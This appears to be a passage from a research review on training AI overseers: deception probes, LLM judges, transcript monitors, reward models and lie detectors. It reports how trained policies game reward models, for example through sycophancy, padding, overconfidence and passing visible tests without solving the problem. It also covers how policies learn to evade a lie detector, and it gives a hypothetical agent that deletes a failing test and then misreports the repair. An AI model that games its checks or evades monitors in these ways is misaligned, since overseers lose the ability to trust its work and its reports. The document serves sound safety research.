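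The model's answer is the same in both halves of each pair, so its wording can't reveal the label. But the instructions differ, so a probe could learn to detect an order to lie instead of an intention to deceive. It might then miss a model that deceives without being told to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) addresses this by training probes on either spontaneous or instructed deception and testing them on the other kind. Training a probe on the same number of unpaired examples, as a further control, would show whether the pairing itself helps.

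### Language-model judges

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied judges that decide whether an answer is correct by comparing it with a reference solution. Many judges accepted some replies that contained no solution. GPT-4o accepted such replies 14.6% of the time on average, and a 72-billion-parameter open model accepted them 66.8% of the time.

To correct this, the researchers generated answers to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each answer, and labeled these fragments incorrect. They added the fragments to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on the combined set. The best comparison is with a judge trained from the same model on the ordinary examples alone.

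| Judge | Average false acceptances | Highest rate on any test | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Ordinary examples and fragments | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Ordinary training had already removed most of the judge's weakness, and adding the fragments to the training data removed most of what was left. This also worked on empty replies that weren't in the added data. The judge's agreement with people, measured by kappa (agreement beyond chance), hardly changed, so the judge had probably not become much more likely to reject correct answers.

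The fragments resemble label-changing edits, but the researchers did not pair them with the full answers. Each fragment is also a single sentence, so length can predict its label. A judge could learn from them to reject short answers, including correct ones. Pairing each fragment with a correct answer of the same length would remove that cue.

*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* tests CDA more directly by training an 8-billion-parameter judge separately for each of six criteria, with and without rewritten answers that should receive the opposite label. Adding the rewritten answers raised average F1 from 87.9 to 90.4. The gain was 4.7 points for detecting made-up claims but only about one point for safety leakage, which was within the variation between runs.

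These results don't show whether misses or false alarms fell. The judges trained with rewrites also had more training examples, so the study can't separate the effect of editing from that of extra data. The test answers came from the same datasets as the training answers, so performance on new data is uncertain.

### Long agent transcripts

One of the six criteria was whether an AI agent had supplied the right parameters to a tool, and F1 on it rose from 88.8 to 89.9. That is a judgement about a single step, but a monitor often has to read a long transcript in which each step depends on earlier ones. None of these studies trained such a monitor on edited transcripts, so they provide no direct evidence that CDA works for monitors of this kind.

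Suppose an agent repairs a program over 40 steps and fixes a bug at step 12. A developer makes a harmful copy of the transcript in which the agent deletes the failing test instead. Later in the copy, a report still lists the deleted test as passing, and the agent's closing summary still describes the repair. A monitor trained on this pair could learn to look for contradictions between steps, which real misconduct may not produce.

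The developer could cut both transcripts at step 12, but the monitor would learn nothing from later evidence, such as an attempt to hide the deletion. Rerunning the agent from the edited step would keep the transcript consistent. However, the two versions might then differ in length, tools and outcome, and the monitor could learn to use any of these differences as a cue.

Another option is to edit the user's instructions and leave the actions unchanged. For example, deleting a test is legitimate if the user asked for it but misconduct if the user forbade it. This prevents the monitor from treating every deletion as harmful. The approach resembles the method for training deception probes. It works only for misconduct that depends on permission, and only if the later steps still make sense under the new instructions.

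Real misconduct is also scarce. If one transcript in 10,000 contained it, a million transcripts would include only about 100 real cases to edit. Developers can turn harmless transcripts into harmful ones, but these show misconduct as the editor imagines it, which may differ from real misconduct. As with reward models, developers would also have to rewrite some harmless transcripts while keeping them harmless, so that the monitor doesn't learn to treat signs of rewriting as signs of misconduct.

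Long transcripts also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. HaloGuard can split a long input into overlapping sections and flag the whole input if any section looks harmful. If it wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless sections and these errors were independent, it would flag 58% of harmless inputs with 20 sections. Errors on overlapping sections are likely to coincide, which would lower this figure. Splitting can also cause misses, because an action that looks harmless in one section may break an instruction in another. According to the HaloGuard report, the system does not inspect tool calls or reason over an agent's full record.

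## What changes when a policy is trained against the overseer?

Most of the tests described so far use answers collected in advance. A policy that trains on an overseer's scores changes how often it writes each kind of answer, and kinds that were rare in the test data can become the most common. A correction can therefore reduce an overseer's errors on a test and still make the resulting policy worse.

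### How training multiplies rare answers

Training a policy to its optimum under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β) and then rescales. Suppose a policy writes plain answers, long answers that pad the same content, and overconfident answers that present guesses as facts. The overseer scores them 0, 2 and 1.5. With β at 0.25, training multiplies the probability of a long answer by e⁸ (about 2,981) and that of an overconfident answer by e⁶ (about 403) before rescaling. The developer then corrects the overseer so that long answers also score 0.

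| Answer | Original probability | Original score | After training | Corrected score | After training on corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 0 | 0.4% | 0 | 10% |
| Long | 8% | 2 | 96% | 0 | 1% |
| Overconfident | 2% | 1.5 | 3% | 1.5 | 89% |

The correction replaces one flaw in the trained policy with another, which a test on the original policy's answers doesn't reveal. In that test, the share of answers the overseer overrates falls from 10% to 2%. But the policy trained against the overseer goes from padding 96% of its answers to being overconfident in 89% of them. Overconfident answers scored well above plain ones even before the correction, and they were rare in the first trained policy only because long answers scored higher still.

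How much this matters depends on how bad each fault is. If a plain answer is worth 1, a padded one 0.8 and an overconfident one 0, average quality falls from 0.77 to 0.11.

A stronger KL penalty limits the shift. With β at 1, only 8% of answers would be overconfident after the correction. Best-of-N sampling without training would give the user an overconfident answer 28% of the time with 16 candidates and 73% with 64.

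### Training too hard on a fixed reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already measured how a policy can get worse as its score rises, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold standard". It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold standard.

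The gold-standard score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold-standard score, measured from its starting value, followed these formulas:

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-N, the gold-standard score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data for N up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for N up to 60,000.

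If a reward model's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, choosing higher-scoring answers would always improve true quality on average, though by less than the increase in score. The fall in the gold-standard score must therefore come from some other kind of error. Errors caused by spurious cues are an obvious candidate, since a policy can learn to produce those cues.

Larger reward models and more training data led to higher gold-standard scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold-standard score at a given distance from the starting policy, so it acted like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They found no simple formula for the effect of data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out. A developer therefore can't use their results to estimate how much further a policy could safely train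 for each thousand edited pairs added.

Overoptimisation also occurs with DPO, which trains without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold standard. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

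### When the correction itself causes the problem

These experiments train a policy increasingly hard against an unchanged overseer. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) instead keep the amount of training fixed and study what happens when a developer corrects the overseer for one cue. They call it reward bias substitution when the policy moves from the corrected cue to another, as in the worked example.

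Their analysis separates two collections of answers. The audit distribution is the fixed set of prompts and answers on which the developer measures the overseer. The policy-induced distribution is what a policy writes after training on the overseer's scores. To classify a correction, they compare the policy that results from the original overseer with the one that results from the corrected overseer:

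| True quality | Other spurious cues unchanged | At least one other spurious cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No visible effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The classification can also depend on the audit distribution, because a correction estimated from human-labeled answers may differ from one estimated from answers labeled by a language model. Lamparth and colleagues treat this sensitivity as a separate kind of failure.

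They define a correction in terms of linear reliance, which is the weight a cue gets when least squares predicts the overseer's score from a list of features of the audit answers. Any change to the overseer that brings one cue's weight closer to zero counts as a single-cue correction. The simplest version subtracts the cue directly:

corrected score = score − (weight on length) × length

A lemma shows that the correction sets the weight on length to exactly zero on the audit distribution and leaves every other weight unchanged. The formula guarantees that zero, so a developer who checks only the length weight will always find that the correction worked.

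### Why a fixed test can't settle the outcome

Their main theorem applies to any test that depends only on the audit distribution, including ranking accuracy and any measure of reliance on cues. Such a test could give the same result for a successful mitigation, a contaminated success, a substitution and an overcorrection, even if it used the true quality of each audit answer.

The proof gives an example of each. Suppose every answer has a length, a confidence and an accuracy, and its true quality is its accuracy. The overseer's score is the sum of all three, and the correction removes length. On the audit distribution, the three features are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Four starting policies produce answers whose features have the same averages and variances, but length is correlated with the other two.

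In this setting, removing length from the score changes the policy's average confidence and average accuracy by −1/β times each one's correlation with length. The table gives the results for β = 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
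| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows have the same overseer, correction and audit answers, so any test on the audit answers must give the same result in each row.

The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 with confidence where this table has −0.5, so confidence falls in the proof's examples of contaminated success and substitution. This fall fits the definitions, which count any change in another spurious cue, but few people would describe it as moving from one bias to another. With the sign reversed, as in this table, confidence rises and the proof still holds.

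A companion theorem shows that testing the trained policies is enough to determine the outcome. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by changes in average quality and average cues between the two policies, so anyone who measures those averages can look up the outcome in the classification. Measuring them is difficult in practice because the developer needs a trustworthy measure of quality and a list of the spurious cues. The test does not cover cues missing from the list.

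Ranking tests also miss changes in the size of the scores. Halving every score doesn't change any rankings, but it has the same effect on training as doubling β. In the worked example, halving the corrected scores would reduce the share of overconfident answers from 89% to 29%. An overseer retrained on edited pairs may well produce scores on a different scale, so a change in the policy could come from the scale as much as from the correction.

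The main theorem depends on the audit answers differing from the starting policy's answers. If the developer draws the audit answers from the starting policy and knows β, they can weight each answer by e^(score/β) and estimate what the trained policy will write. In the worked example, a sample of 1,000 answers would contain about 20 overconfident ones, enough to predict the problem. But suppose one answer in 100,000 had another fault and received a score of 3.5. Answers with that fault would make up 57% of the trained policy's answers, yet a sample of 1,000 would have only a 1% chance of including one.

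Ordinary benchmarks may still help to predict an outcome, although the theorem proves that they can't guarantee it. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers trained ten reward models on data with varying amounts of label noise. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the results under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies.

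### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To test for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO. In this form of reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how their scores compare. Each answer's score was its reward from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, minus λ points per 100 tokens. The researchers trained four policies at each of three values of λ.

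They then gave the policies multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, each policy also had to state the probability that its answer was right. The last row gives the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated probability than an incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
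|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but it also lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 15 points and made the policies slightly more confident. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty must have caused these changes. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the correction had done no harm.

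Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution, with confidence as the new cue. The evidence for lower accuracy is stronger than the evidence for that explanation. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but about four fifths of the increase came from the fall in accuracy. The researchers did not check whether the reward model scored the policy's more confident answers higher. They rely on earlier findings that reward models score confident answers higher than hedged ones, and reason that a length penalty discourages hedging. A heavy penalty might also have damaged the policy's recall of facts in some other way.

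The size of the effect is also uncertain. With λ at 8, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment used one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

Other cues were available. In an independent audit of the same reward model, 10 of 17 candidate features raised its scores even though a stronger language model rated them unfavorably. These features included triple spaces between words and invented supporting details. The audit did not examine confidence.

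A policy can also become more sycophantic when length is no longer rewarded, if its shorter answers tend to be more agreeable. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the post. This is only a correlation, and in the length-penalty experiment there was no clear change in how often the policies gave in to a user who questioned their answers.

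### Re-testing two published corrections

Two methods correct a reward model's length bias without retraining the model. Post-hoc reward calibration fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the scores. Mechanistic reward shaping finds a direction in the reward model's activations that distinguishes long answers from short ones, and removes it. Lamparth and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the second method, applied both to five reward models. They then used each reward model to select the highest-scoring of 64 answers from a small Llama model.

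Calibration reduced the usual measure of length bias, the average absolute correlation between score and length with answers to all prompts pooled, from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt. If some prompts get both longer answers and higher scores, the pooled curve is too steep, and subtracting it can make the reward model favour short answers within each prompt. The table gives the within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval prompts and the length-adjusted rate at which a judge preferred the corrected model's choice to the original model's.

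| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, calibrated | Win rate, calibrated | Correlation, activation method | Win rate, activation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.005 | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RM-RB2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | −0.011 | 46.2% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.087 | 51.5% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 0.032 | 51.7% |
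| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 0.041 | 51.8% |

After calibration, four of the five models favoured shorter answers, and three of those had a stronger length bias than before. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, calibration instead made all four newer models favour longer answers more strongly than before. One of them chose correct solutions 71.5% of the time before calibration and 67.9% after.

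The effects on AlpacaEval win rates were small, and the remaining length bias did not predict them well. Among the calibrated models, the one with the strongest remaining bias also had the best win rate. The activation method almost eliminated the bias in Llama-3.1-8B-RM-RB2, but the model's choices got worse. A correction can pass a pooled test and fail a within-prompt one, and even passing the within-prompt test doesn't guarantee better answers. The researchers measured no other cues in the chosen answers, so they can't tell whether the failures were substitutions or overcorrections.

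### What this means for edited data

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. In five, including the two whose methods they re-tested themselves, policy quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others reported better policies, and the remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on policy quality. None of the 30 reported enough to confirm that its mitigation worked.

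The group of 12 includes RRM, Crome and the edited pairs of Kim and colleagues, all classed as closest to success but not certified. RRM tracked only length in the policy's answers, and length is one of the cues it is supposed to correct. Kim and colleagues also tracked only length. Crome tracked both length and refusals of harmless prompts. Under best-of-N, these refusals were between 0.1 and 0.7 percentage points more common than with the ordinary reward model. None of the three measured confidence, so a change like the one in the length-penalty experiment could have gone unnoticed. The survey does not cover the recipe of Bharadwaj and colleagues.

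*Reward Bias Substitution* tested a penalty and two post-hoc corrections, so it is only indirect evidence about CDA. The most similar edited-data method is probably the mixed pair, which can turn a reward for length into a penalty on it. Tie labels are meant to produce a weight of zero, a milder correction than the one that lowered TriviaQA accuracy.

The theory applies in part to counterfactual augmentation. Its general definition covers any method that makes the overseer rely less on one chosen cue, including retraining a reward model on edited pairs that target length. RRM and Crome fit this definition less well because they don't target a particular cue. The exact lemma applies only to direct subtraction, because retraining can also change the weights on other cues, as it did for formatting in the earlier linear example.

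With edited data, substitution can therefore begin during either the overseer's retraining or the policy's training. In the first case, the overseer comes to rely more on another cue, which an audit can detect if it measures that cue. In the second, the overseer's other weights stay the same and the policy moves to another cue, as in the worked example.

Lamparth and colleagues expect the main theorem's conclusion to hold for methods that change the training data, but they give no separate proof. The construction supports this expectation because it uses only the overseer's scores before and after the correction. The calculation is the same whether the developer obtained the corrected scores by subtraction or by retraining. The companion theorem applies directly because it requires only the two trained policies. Contrast sets can't confirm success either.

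### Tests that would detect substitution

Most of the tests that Lamparth and colleagues recommend involve running the corrected overseer with a policy:

- **Optimise against both versions.** The developer uses the original and corrected overseers for best-of-N or a short run of reinforcement learning from the same starting policy, then compares the quality of the answers. The judge of quality should not follow the same instructions as the overseer.
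- **Measure cues that the correction did not target.** These should include at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and preferably formatting and hedging.
- **Repeat with another starting policy.** The main theorem's four outcomes differ only in the starting policy, so the developer should use at least two from different model families.
- **Report the spread of scores before and after.** A change in scale can alter the policy without altering any ranking.
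- **Use more than one audit set.** One could have human labels and another labels from a language model.
- **Try weaker corrections if quality falls.** If removing half of the length effect improves on the original overseer, the full correction went too far. If no partial correction helps, length was probably carrying useful information.

Retraining on edited pairs has no built-in way to apply a correction at half strength. A developer could approximate this by putting the original and retrained overseers' scores on the same scale and averaging them.

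Even a full set of these tests can show only that the policy did not switch to exploiting any of the measured cues. If the policy finds a new fault in the overseer, the developer can add examples of it to the training data and repeat the process.

### Training with a lie detector

A policy can also learn to evade a monitor. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a detector that reads a language model's activations and flags deceptive answers. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicts information given earlier in the conversation. They trained the detector on 5% of the data and used it to help label the rest.

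The labels imitate annotators who prefer a lie unless the detector catches it. An undetected lie is worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, a policy that lies without regard to the detector averages 2 − 3t points, which is less than a truthful answer earns when t exceeds one third. In the experiments, t ranged from about 35% to almost 100%, depending on how many false alarms the researchers allowed. The policy therefore rarely benefited from lying indiscriminately, although it always benefited from lies that the detector missed.

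Some policies trained by GRPO learned to do this and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. Others became honest. Cundy and Gleave identify three factors that made honesty more likely:

- a detector that catches a larger share of lies
- a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to an honest starting model
- less exploration during training

DPO learns from a fixed set of answers instead of sampling new ones, so it explores less. With realistic detectors, DPO kept the deception rate below 25%.

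Suppose the starting policy tells the truth 99% of the time and an undetectable lie 1% of the time. If the lie scores one point more, then under the optimum formula, training multiplies its odds by e^(1/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. Undetected lies would then make up 3% of answers with β at 1, 36% with β at 0.25 and more than 99% with β at 0.1. A better detector that left only one such lie in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers would reduce the figure to 5% at β = 0.25, but only to 96% at β = 0.1. With a weak KL penalty, even very rare undetected lies can come to make up most answers, provided that the policy finds them during training.

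These results come from small Llama models that their developers had already trained to be honest, and from simulated annotators with a fixed preference for undetected lies. Cundy and Gleave used the detector only to label data, so the policy never trained directly on the detector's output. They did not use CDA, but they observed that the detector relied somewhat on the syntax of an answer. Training the detector on edited pairs that change the wording but keep the lie could reduce that reliance and help it catch more lies. Whether the policy then became honest would still depend on which lies remained undetected and how easily the policy could find them during training.

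## Can retraining on the policy's own exploits keep up?

Once a policy has learned to exploit a fault in the reward model, its outputs give the developer many examples of the fault, which planned edits can't supply. The developer can add these to the preference data as rejected answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. This way, the developer doesn't have to guess in advance which cues the reward model overrates.

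However, the resulting pairs are less precise than planned edits, because an exploit usually differs in many ways from the better answer it is paired with. Someone also has to recognise that the exploit is worse, and the reward model can't help because it gave the exploit a high score.

### Training a policy to find the faults

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, describe a method called Adv-RM, which looks for exploits before ordinary training begins. It uses reinforcement learning to train a separate adversarial policy to write poor answers that score well. A second reward model helps to identify the poor ones without human labels. Let R₁ be the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ the score from the second model, and T the average R₁ of the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. The adversarial policy's reward is

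R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above T, and R₁ − C otherwise

The constant C is large enough that an answer scoring below T always earns less reward than one scoring above it. The researchers standardised the scores and tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ at 8, an answer that the first model scores at 1 and the second at −2 earns 17, while an answer that both models score at 1 earns −7. The adversarial policy therefore learns to write answers that the first model scores high and the second scores very low.

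Disagreement between the two models indicates low quality only when it is large. In a simulation where a bigger reward model's scores were treated as the true quality, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary answers (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation for the adversarial policy's answers (−0.70). The method therefore keeps an adversarial answer only if the disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. Human annotators compared 50 pairs for each of three leading reward models and judged the higher-scoring answer worse in 79% to 100% of cases, so the assumed labels were usually right.

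In each round, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data. Each pair had an adversarial answer as the loser and an above-average-scoring answer from the starting policy as the winner. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, so they stopped.

They tested the result by training 8-billion-parameter policies on real preference data. With the retrained reward model, the policy kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary one. In the simulation, the policy's peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was protection against the later decline. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.29% to 83.99%, so a developer looking only at that benchmark would have missed most of the improvement.

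RRM, which creates new pairs by moving answers to other prompts, was also a strong baseline in these tests. Adv-RM was more stable, but it took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training of a reward model and policy, because each round requires training another adversarial policy (192 hours) and another reward model (32 hours). RRM and Adv-RM can also be combined.

Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfitted to the adversarial answers because they were too similar to each other. This resembles the diminishing returns from human edits, where workers kept making the same kinds of change.

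### A reward model that was hacked again

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, took their exploits from a policy's ordinary training. The policy, a 35-billion-parameter language model, wrote a counsellor's next reply in a conversation. Its reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. To measure quality independently, they used MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient for ten turns and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6. Over 200 training steps, the reward model's score kept rising, but the MindEval rating peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37.

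In another run, a language model had listed 20 habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, such as asking several questions at once and restating the patient's message at length before asking anything. Baldo and colleagues used the list to build about 15,000 pairs of replies, which they added to the original 30,000 or so. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt. The winner had none of the habits and scored above the 75th percentile under the old reward model, while the loser had at least one.

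The reward model's test accuracy was 78.48% before retraining and 78.61% after. When the researchers trained a policy on the retrained model, the policy's MindEval rating again rose and then fell, while its score from the reward model kept rising.

Baldo and colleagues then listed 15 habits that appeared in a run with the retrained reward model, and they describe these as mostly different from the first set. That fits the pattern Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. But at least six of the 15 descriptions closely match earlier ones, including asking several questions at once, restating the patient's message and explaining the clinical reasons for a suggestion. Retraining therefore seems to have left some targeted faults in place as well as exposing new ones. The paper doesn't report how common each habit became, so it is unclear whether the old faults or the new ones did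 more damage.

Two of the new habits involve replies that are too short, such as a sign-off of one or two words. Most of the habits on the first list make replies longer, so the rejected replies in the added pairs were probably longer than the preferred ones. The retrained reward model may therefore have learned to penalize length, as a model trained on mixed pairs can.

### Penalties written during training

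Baldo and colleagues propose leaving the reward model alone and correcting its score while the policy trains. Their method, Dynalize, works as follows:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent replies with their scores. It looks for bad habits in replies that scored above the average for their prompt.
2. It can add one penalty to a list, provided that it finds the habit in replies to at least two prompts. A second check rejects penalties that duplicate existing ones.
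3. A smaller language model checks every new reply against the whole list.
4. The policy's reward is the reward model's score minus 0.5 for each penalty that applies.
5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled replies triggers it any more.

Steps 1 and 2 run in the background, so the policy doesn't have to wait for them. The researchers also tested the method on short stories, with a different reward model and a benchmark scored from 0 to 100.

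| Task and checkpoint | Reward model alone | With penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, best | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, final | 3.37 | 3.80 |
| Stories, best | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories, final | 54.8 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the best result and limited the later decline. They also helped when combined with the retrained reward model. On new conversations, replies from the policy trained without penalties showed more than four of the listed habits on average, compared with fewer than two for the policy trained with them.

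The same language model wrote the penalties and rated the MindEval conversations, so its ratings might reflect the same biases as the penalties. Two other judges also gave higher ratings to the policy trained with penalties, by 0.46 and 0.64 points late in training, compared with 0.45 for the original judge. However, all three judges are language models and may share biases. The largest gain was on the MindEval criterion that covers repetitive and formulaic replies, which is close to what the penalties target. The late-training gain averaged about 0.29 points on the other four criteria. The results don't include an estimate of how much the ratings vary between training runs.

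The method adds computation throughout training, since a language model has to check every reply the policy writes. It also responds to faults only after they appear. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew as it had without penalties, until a penalty explicitly covered that opening. Faults that are rare, or that the language model doesn't recognise as faults, never get a penalty. Baldo and colleagues still think the method takes fewer resources than retraining, because the developer doesn't have to train another reward model or restart the policy.

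### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies partly measure different things. Bukharin and colleagues measured how long training stayed stable, while Baldo and colleagues looked at whether quality eventually fell. A retrained reward model that delayed the fall without preventing it would succeed by the first measure and fail by the second. Baldo and colleagues don't quantify any delay. They also retrained only once, whereas Adv-RM used a second round to find faults in its first correction.

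How they chose the pairs may matter more. In Adv-RM, the old reward model ranked every added pair wrongly, so each pair gave it an error to correct. Baldo and colleagues required the winner to have a high score but set no condition on the loser's score. If the losers' scores were spread like those of replies in general, the old reward model would already have ranked seven out of eight pairs correctly and learned little from them. The true share of correctly ranked pairs may be lower, since the reward model tended to favour the listed habits.

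Using the old score to choose winners can also reinforce faults that nobody has listed. Suppose such a fault raises scores and so appears in half of the winners but only a fifth of the losers. If the fault occurs independently in the two replies, the winner alone has it in 40% of pairs and the loser alone in 10%. The reward model would then be retrained on data where the reply with the fault wins four out of five of the pairs in which only one reply has it.

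Bukharin and colleagues took a similar risk by choosing winners that had scored above average, although that is a weaker filter. Neither study used minimal edits. For example, a developer could delete two of the three questions in a reply and leave the rest unchanged. Any unlisted fault would then be in both versions, so it could not predict the label.

The adversaries also exposed different faults. Adv-RM's adversarial policy is rewarded for answers on which two reward models disagree, so it misses faults that both models share. The counselling policy learned fluent habits that do little harm in one reply but become tiresome when they appear in most replies. Two reward models trained on the same preferences might well both give such habits high scores.

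*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this explanation. The researchers trained an adversary to raise the score of a fixed reward model while avoiding detection by an auditor, a classifier that reads the reward model's internal activity. They then compared their method with two other defences, Adv-RM and a reward model retrained on their adversary's answers. Their method uses the auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious answers throughout training. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. "Cheating on code" means passing visible tests without solving the problem.

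| Training | Sycophancy | Cheating on code | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% | 44.8 |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% | 79.2 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% | 72.8 |
| Reward model retrained on the new adversary's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% | 70.4 |
| Auditor active during training | 36.4% | 18.4% | 78.6 |

Adv-RM prevented about 60% of the rise in sycophancy and 39% of the rise in cheating. Beigi and colleagues attribute the rest to biases that both of its reward models learned from the same data. Retraining on the new adversary's answers prevented somewhat more of both, but both retrained models produced less helpful policies.

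Beigi and colleagues call retraining a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around. Their final scores are consistent with this but don't show that the policy found new exploits, because a reward model that had only partly learned the correction would produce similar scores.

Resistance to one kind of exploit also carries over unevenly to others. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained a reward model to resist simple changes to characters and words. The success rate of such attacks fell from 93% to 67%, but that of attacks that replaced words with plausible alternatives fell only from 99% to 96%. A reward model trained against several kinds of attack produced slightly better policies. With the weaker of two KL penalties, a judge preferred answers from the policy trained with this reward model 46% of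 the time and answers from the ordinary policy 42% of the time.

Differences in how quality was measured could also explain part of the disagreement. Bukharin and colleagues judged answers to 128 separate prompts, where a judge can't notice that every answer follows the same pattern. MindEval covers ten turns with the same patient, so repetition is easier to see. However, the policy's decline on MindEval doesn't depend on the reward model seeing only one reply at a time. Baldo and colleagues also trained a policy on conversations containing up to four of its own replies, where the reward model could see the earlier ones. The rating still rose and then fell.

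### What repeated rounds gain

Neither study shows what happens over many rounds. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of retraining in a small simulation. In each round, the current policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter "gold standard" reward model labelled the better one. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on these labels and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it. Because the labels came from the gold standard, the old reward model's errors could not affect them.

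The small reward model's scores moved closer to the gold standard with each round, and the policies improved. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold-standard score became negative once the policy moved far enough from its starting point, but by the fourth it stayed positive at the same distance.

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of handling data from earlier rounds. Keeping all of it worked best. Drawing a fixed number of examples from all the rounds came next, slightly ahead of using only the latest round. The latest round alone gave much better results than the first round's data with the same number of prompts, so labels on the current policy's answers were more useful than labels on the starting policy's.

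Older data is useful because a corrected fault can disappear from the new data. In the earlier example of padding and overconfidence, the policy trained on the corrected scores rarely padded its answers, so a reward model trained from scratch on only those answers could start to reward padding again. Keeping all the data prevents this, but training the reward model then takes more compute each round.

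Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most reliable. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it didn't recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a newer reward model. Starting from a point between the original and latest policies worked better on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover. A developer who finds an exploit late in training may therefore have to discard the policy as well as correct the reward model.

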